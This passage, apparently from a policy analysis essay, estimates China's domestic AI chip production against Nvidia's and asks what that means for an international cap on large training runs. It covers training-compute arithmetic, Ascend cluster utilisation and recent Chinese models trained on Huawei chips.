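McGuire got a similar answer from his own assumptions. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, a million chips in 2026 (half of them 910Cs and half 950s) and 2 million 950s in 2027. His aggressive case doubles each year's total. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would increase output by 50 percent a year, with each new model making up 20 percent of output in its first year and 80 percent in its second. In the median case, Huawei's computing power starts at under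 3 percent of Nvidia's and falls to 1 percent by 2027. In the aggressive case, it falls from 5 percent in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

Huawei seems to have done better than his median case. It probably made about 800,000 chips in 2025, as in his aggressive case, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between his median and aggressive cases. His conclusion still holds, because Huawei stays far behind even in the aggressive case.

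The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its 2028 chips would have 3.2 percent of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, compared with about 1 percent of the computing power.

American developers also start with far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. Without foreign parts, Chinese plants at their 2026 rate would need about three and a half years to supply one developer with as much computing power as OpenAI had then.

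American buyers would resume expanding as soon as a cap collapsed. After a production cap, both sides would have to restart their AI chip lines, but the United States would probably get new chips first because TSMC works much faster than SMIC. China could get ahead for a while if it had stored parts and the United States had not. A lead of a few months would matter more if the cap had kept both sides' stocks small, but China would have trouble keeping it against a much larger industry.

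### Against a single training run

The computing that a cluster puts into a model is

FLOP = N × F × u × t

where N is the number of H100e, F the speed of an H100, t the time in seconds, and u the utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for one another, or for a restart after a failure.

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 16-bit training unless a developer says otherwise, and the same assumption is used here. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100e running for 90 days deliver

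100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about eight hours.

A run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have been close to the frontier in 2025. The largest run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶, in February 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but marks that figure as speculative.

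There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they would reach roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. This extrapolation may be too high if Grok 4 was ahead of the trend.

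The table gives the number of H100e needed to finish each run in 90 days. The last column shows how long China would take to make them at 42,000 H100e a month, the rate it could sustain with domestic memory in 2026.

| Size of run | FLOP | H100e at 35% utilisation | H100e at 15% | Time to make the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 370 | 870 | 6 to 15 hours |
| Ten times the limit | 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 8,700 | 3 to 6 days |
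| First reached by Grok 3 | 10²⁶ | 37,000 | 87,000 | 4 to 9 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 | 430,000 | 4 to 10 months |
| Trend for the end of 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 million | 4.3 million | 4 to 9 years |

Without a cap, the bottom row would keep rising, but an effective cap on training would keep it constant. If nobody trained anything larger for several years, the largest models would still be those trained before the agreement, while China's stock of chips grew. In the earlier example of a use cap that collapses in 2030, China has 3.7 to 4.7 million H100e of domestically made chips on the day it leaves. At 35 percent utilisation, about half of them could complete a training run that matches the trend for the end of 2026 within three months, if Chinese engineers could link them together.

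### Experiments and inference

A developer needs far more computing power than its final training runs consume. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending. They accounted for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models.

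These shares measure spending, which should roughly track chip time. The run in the example uses 100,000 H100e for three months, equivalent to about 25,000 for a year. If that were 10 to 23 percent of a developer's research compute, the developer would need roughly 110,000 to 260,000 H100e for the full year. Because it could use the same chips for experiments before and after the final run, it would need more chips than the run itself uses, but not ten times as many.

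A developer that also serves customers needs more chips than one that only trains models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and inference (running finished models) in 2025. A Chinese developer with the same split would need 220,000 to 510,000 H100e, which Chinese plants could make without foreign parts in five months to a year.

A government in a hurry could save compute by keeping a new model for its own use instead of serving the public, and by copying methods that others had tested. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy in this way. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from, fits this pattern. Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. After a long cap, there might also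 be nobody to copy, because no developer would have recent experience of what works at a larger scale.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever worked, also uses chips inefficiently. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, and slow memory limits how fast they can do this. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5 to 20 percent for this stage. A reserve made up mostly of 950PRs would be especially weak at reinforcement learning.

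### Linking tens of thousands of Ascends

Matching 100,000 H100e would take nearly 200,000 Ascend 950s. Training spreads one model across all the chips, which must exchange results constantly, so the network matters almost as much as the chips.

Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others at the same time. Each chip can send only about 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is slower than Nvidia's rack, at 400 gigabytes a second per chip, but maintains that speed across 384 chips.

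The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips, though Huawei can't give all of them full-speed connections to one another. It puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and then connects eight such groups. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip crosses shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how well the system handles this. Its speed will depend on whether programmers can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

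A full SuperPoD of 950s equals about 4,100 H100e, so the example needs 24 SuperPoDs, with slower links between them. Huawei says it will soon be able to connect up to 100,000 chips in one cluster, according to The Straits Times. That would be about 50,000 H100e. The 256,000-chip cluster that Huawei says it is testing would provide around 130,000 H100e if all the chips were 950s. These are plans and partial deployments, and nobody outside Huawei has shown how such a cluster performs in training.

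### How much of the rated speed Ascend chips deliver

Developers program Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei first released it in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a single training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This is serious evidence against Ascend as it stood in 2025, because DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in China at getting performance out of difficult hardware.

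Huawei's engineers were already reporting better results in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation. That was a 58.7 percent improvement on their starting point, which must have been about 19 percent. Much of the gain came from software, such as keeping the chips supplied with tasks and combining small operations into larger ones.

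Thirty percent utilization isn't low even for Nvidia chips. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on Nvidia's H800. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for a run on Nvidia's much faster B300, or 18 percent including slow periods after restarts. Fast chips are harder to keep busy, so a B300 at 21 percent still does far more work than an Ascend at 30 percent. Different models also suit different hardware, so these figures aren't a basis for ranking the two companies, but they do suggest that 35 percent is optimistic for anyone.

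The most useful test is a much larger Chinese run. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a language model called LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 and said it had trained it from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card says the company trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual approximation is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

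6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

Meituan hasn't named the chip. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports that Meituan used Huawei's communication library, and outside developers infer that the chips were 910Cs. The training run took more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which summarises Meituan's account. If 50,000 chips took exactly 30 days, each averaged about 78 trillion operations a second.

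The utilisation depends on what Meituan counts as a chip. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for one of Huawei's large Ascend systems, uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations a second, which probably refers to one of the 910C's two dies. Meituan reached 22 percent of that peak, or only about 10 percent of the full chip's peak if it counted whole 910Cs. Either figure would be lower if the run took much longer than a month, as Meituan's mention of "millions of accelerator-days" suggests.

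xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, relays a claim of more than 30 percent. At that rate, even with the smaller peak, the cluster would have finished in about 22 days. Perhaps the claim describes the best stretches, after Meituan had tuned its software, while the average includes failures and slow early weeks. The approximation also leaves out some of the work that long documents require.

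For a large run on Ascend chips, 15 percent utilisation therefore looks like a safer assumption than 35. The 100,000 H100e in the example would then deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and pass 10²⁴ in 19 hours. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues more generally that Chinese developers can train on weaker domestic chips at a higher cost. Poor utilisation means they need more chips or more time.

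CANN should improve as more developers use it. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which Chinese developers, short of Nvidia chips, use Ascend chips heavily and report problems to Huawei. A cap on training would weaken this loop, because nobody could legally run the large jobs that expose the worst faults. If the cap collapsed, China might have many more chips but little recent practice in using them together, though American engineers would be out of practice too.

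### What developers have trained on Ascend

Claims that a model "runs on Huawei chips" can refer to pre-training, post-training or inference, which need very different amounts of computing. Pre-training builds a model's basic abilities from trillions of tokens of text and is the hardest of the three for a cluster to handle. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts an already trained model and usually needs much less computing. Inference, or running the trained model, can often be done on a few chips at a time.

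Inference on Chinese chips is now routine. DeepSeek plans to run its models on its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, though leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia hardware, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. The Ascend chips would equal about 80,000 H100e, and DeepSeek could use them for training after a cap collapsed if the network connecting them was good enough.

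A Huawei-led team has also post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system, as *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes. The team updated all of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, which is harder than training a small added layer. But this doesn't show that the chips can pre-train such a model, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*.

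Full training on Chinese chips is newer and rarer. In January 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-Image, an image model it said was trained entirely on Ascend chips, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). In early June, Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training. LongCat-2.0 came out at the end of that month.

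In November, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which it had pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The model uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, so the run would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP if it covered more than 10 trillion tokens, less than a third of Meituan's token count. Faisal calls it the largest open model trained entirely on Chinese technology, which can't be right if Meituan's account is true.

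LongCat-2.0 is the strongest of these cases, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Meituan. Anyone can now download the model and test it, but testing doesn't reveal what hardware trained it. In Meituan's tests, it narrowly beat GPT-5.5 on one set of programming problems and fell well short of Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that it also trailed Google's and OpenAI's models on several general tests. A run with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute can apparently produce a useful model, at least when its developer can learn from others.

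The run is better evidence about Huawei's systems and software than about China's production reserve. If the chips were 910Cs, many probably contained dies made by TSMC and Korean memory. Nobody has yet reported a run of that size on Ascend 950s, the chips China would have to rely on after a collapse.

### Losing a race or crossing a threshold

The two countries' chip output is the relevant comparison for American officials who worry about losing a race. More computing power lets a country run more experiments, serve more users and train larger models, so the ratio matters for as long as the race continues. If China broke out of the cap using domestically produced chips, it would be far behind on that measure, unless the cap had lasted long enough to greatly narrow the gap between the two industries.

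The ratio should do little to reassure anyone who thinks models above a certain size are dangerous whoever trains them. Even in McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, which he treats as a sign of weakness. A single SuperPoD of 950s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days at 35 percent utilisation, or 19 days at 15 percent.

For a threshold that low, new chip production hardly matters unless the cap also removed the chips China already has. Fewer than a thousand H100e would be enough, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million in total by the end of 2025. New production becomes decisive if the parties have destroyed their chips, or if the danger begins at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, because a developer would then need a large share of a country's chips in one place. Better training methods could lower that threshold during the cap.

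An American lead in chips wouldn't stop China from crossing such a threshold. If both governments dropped the limit, American companies would probably cross the threshold first, since each of the five largest already used more than half a million H100e at the end of 2025.
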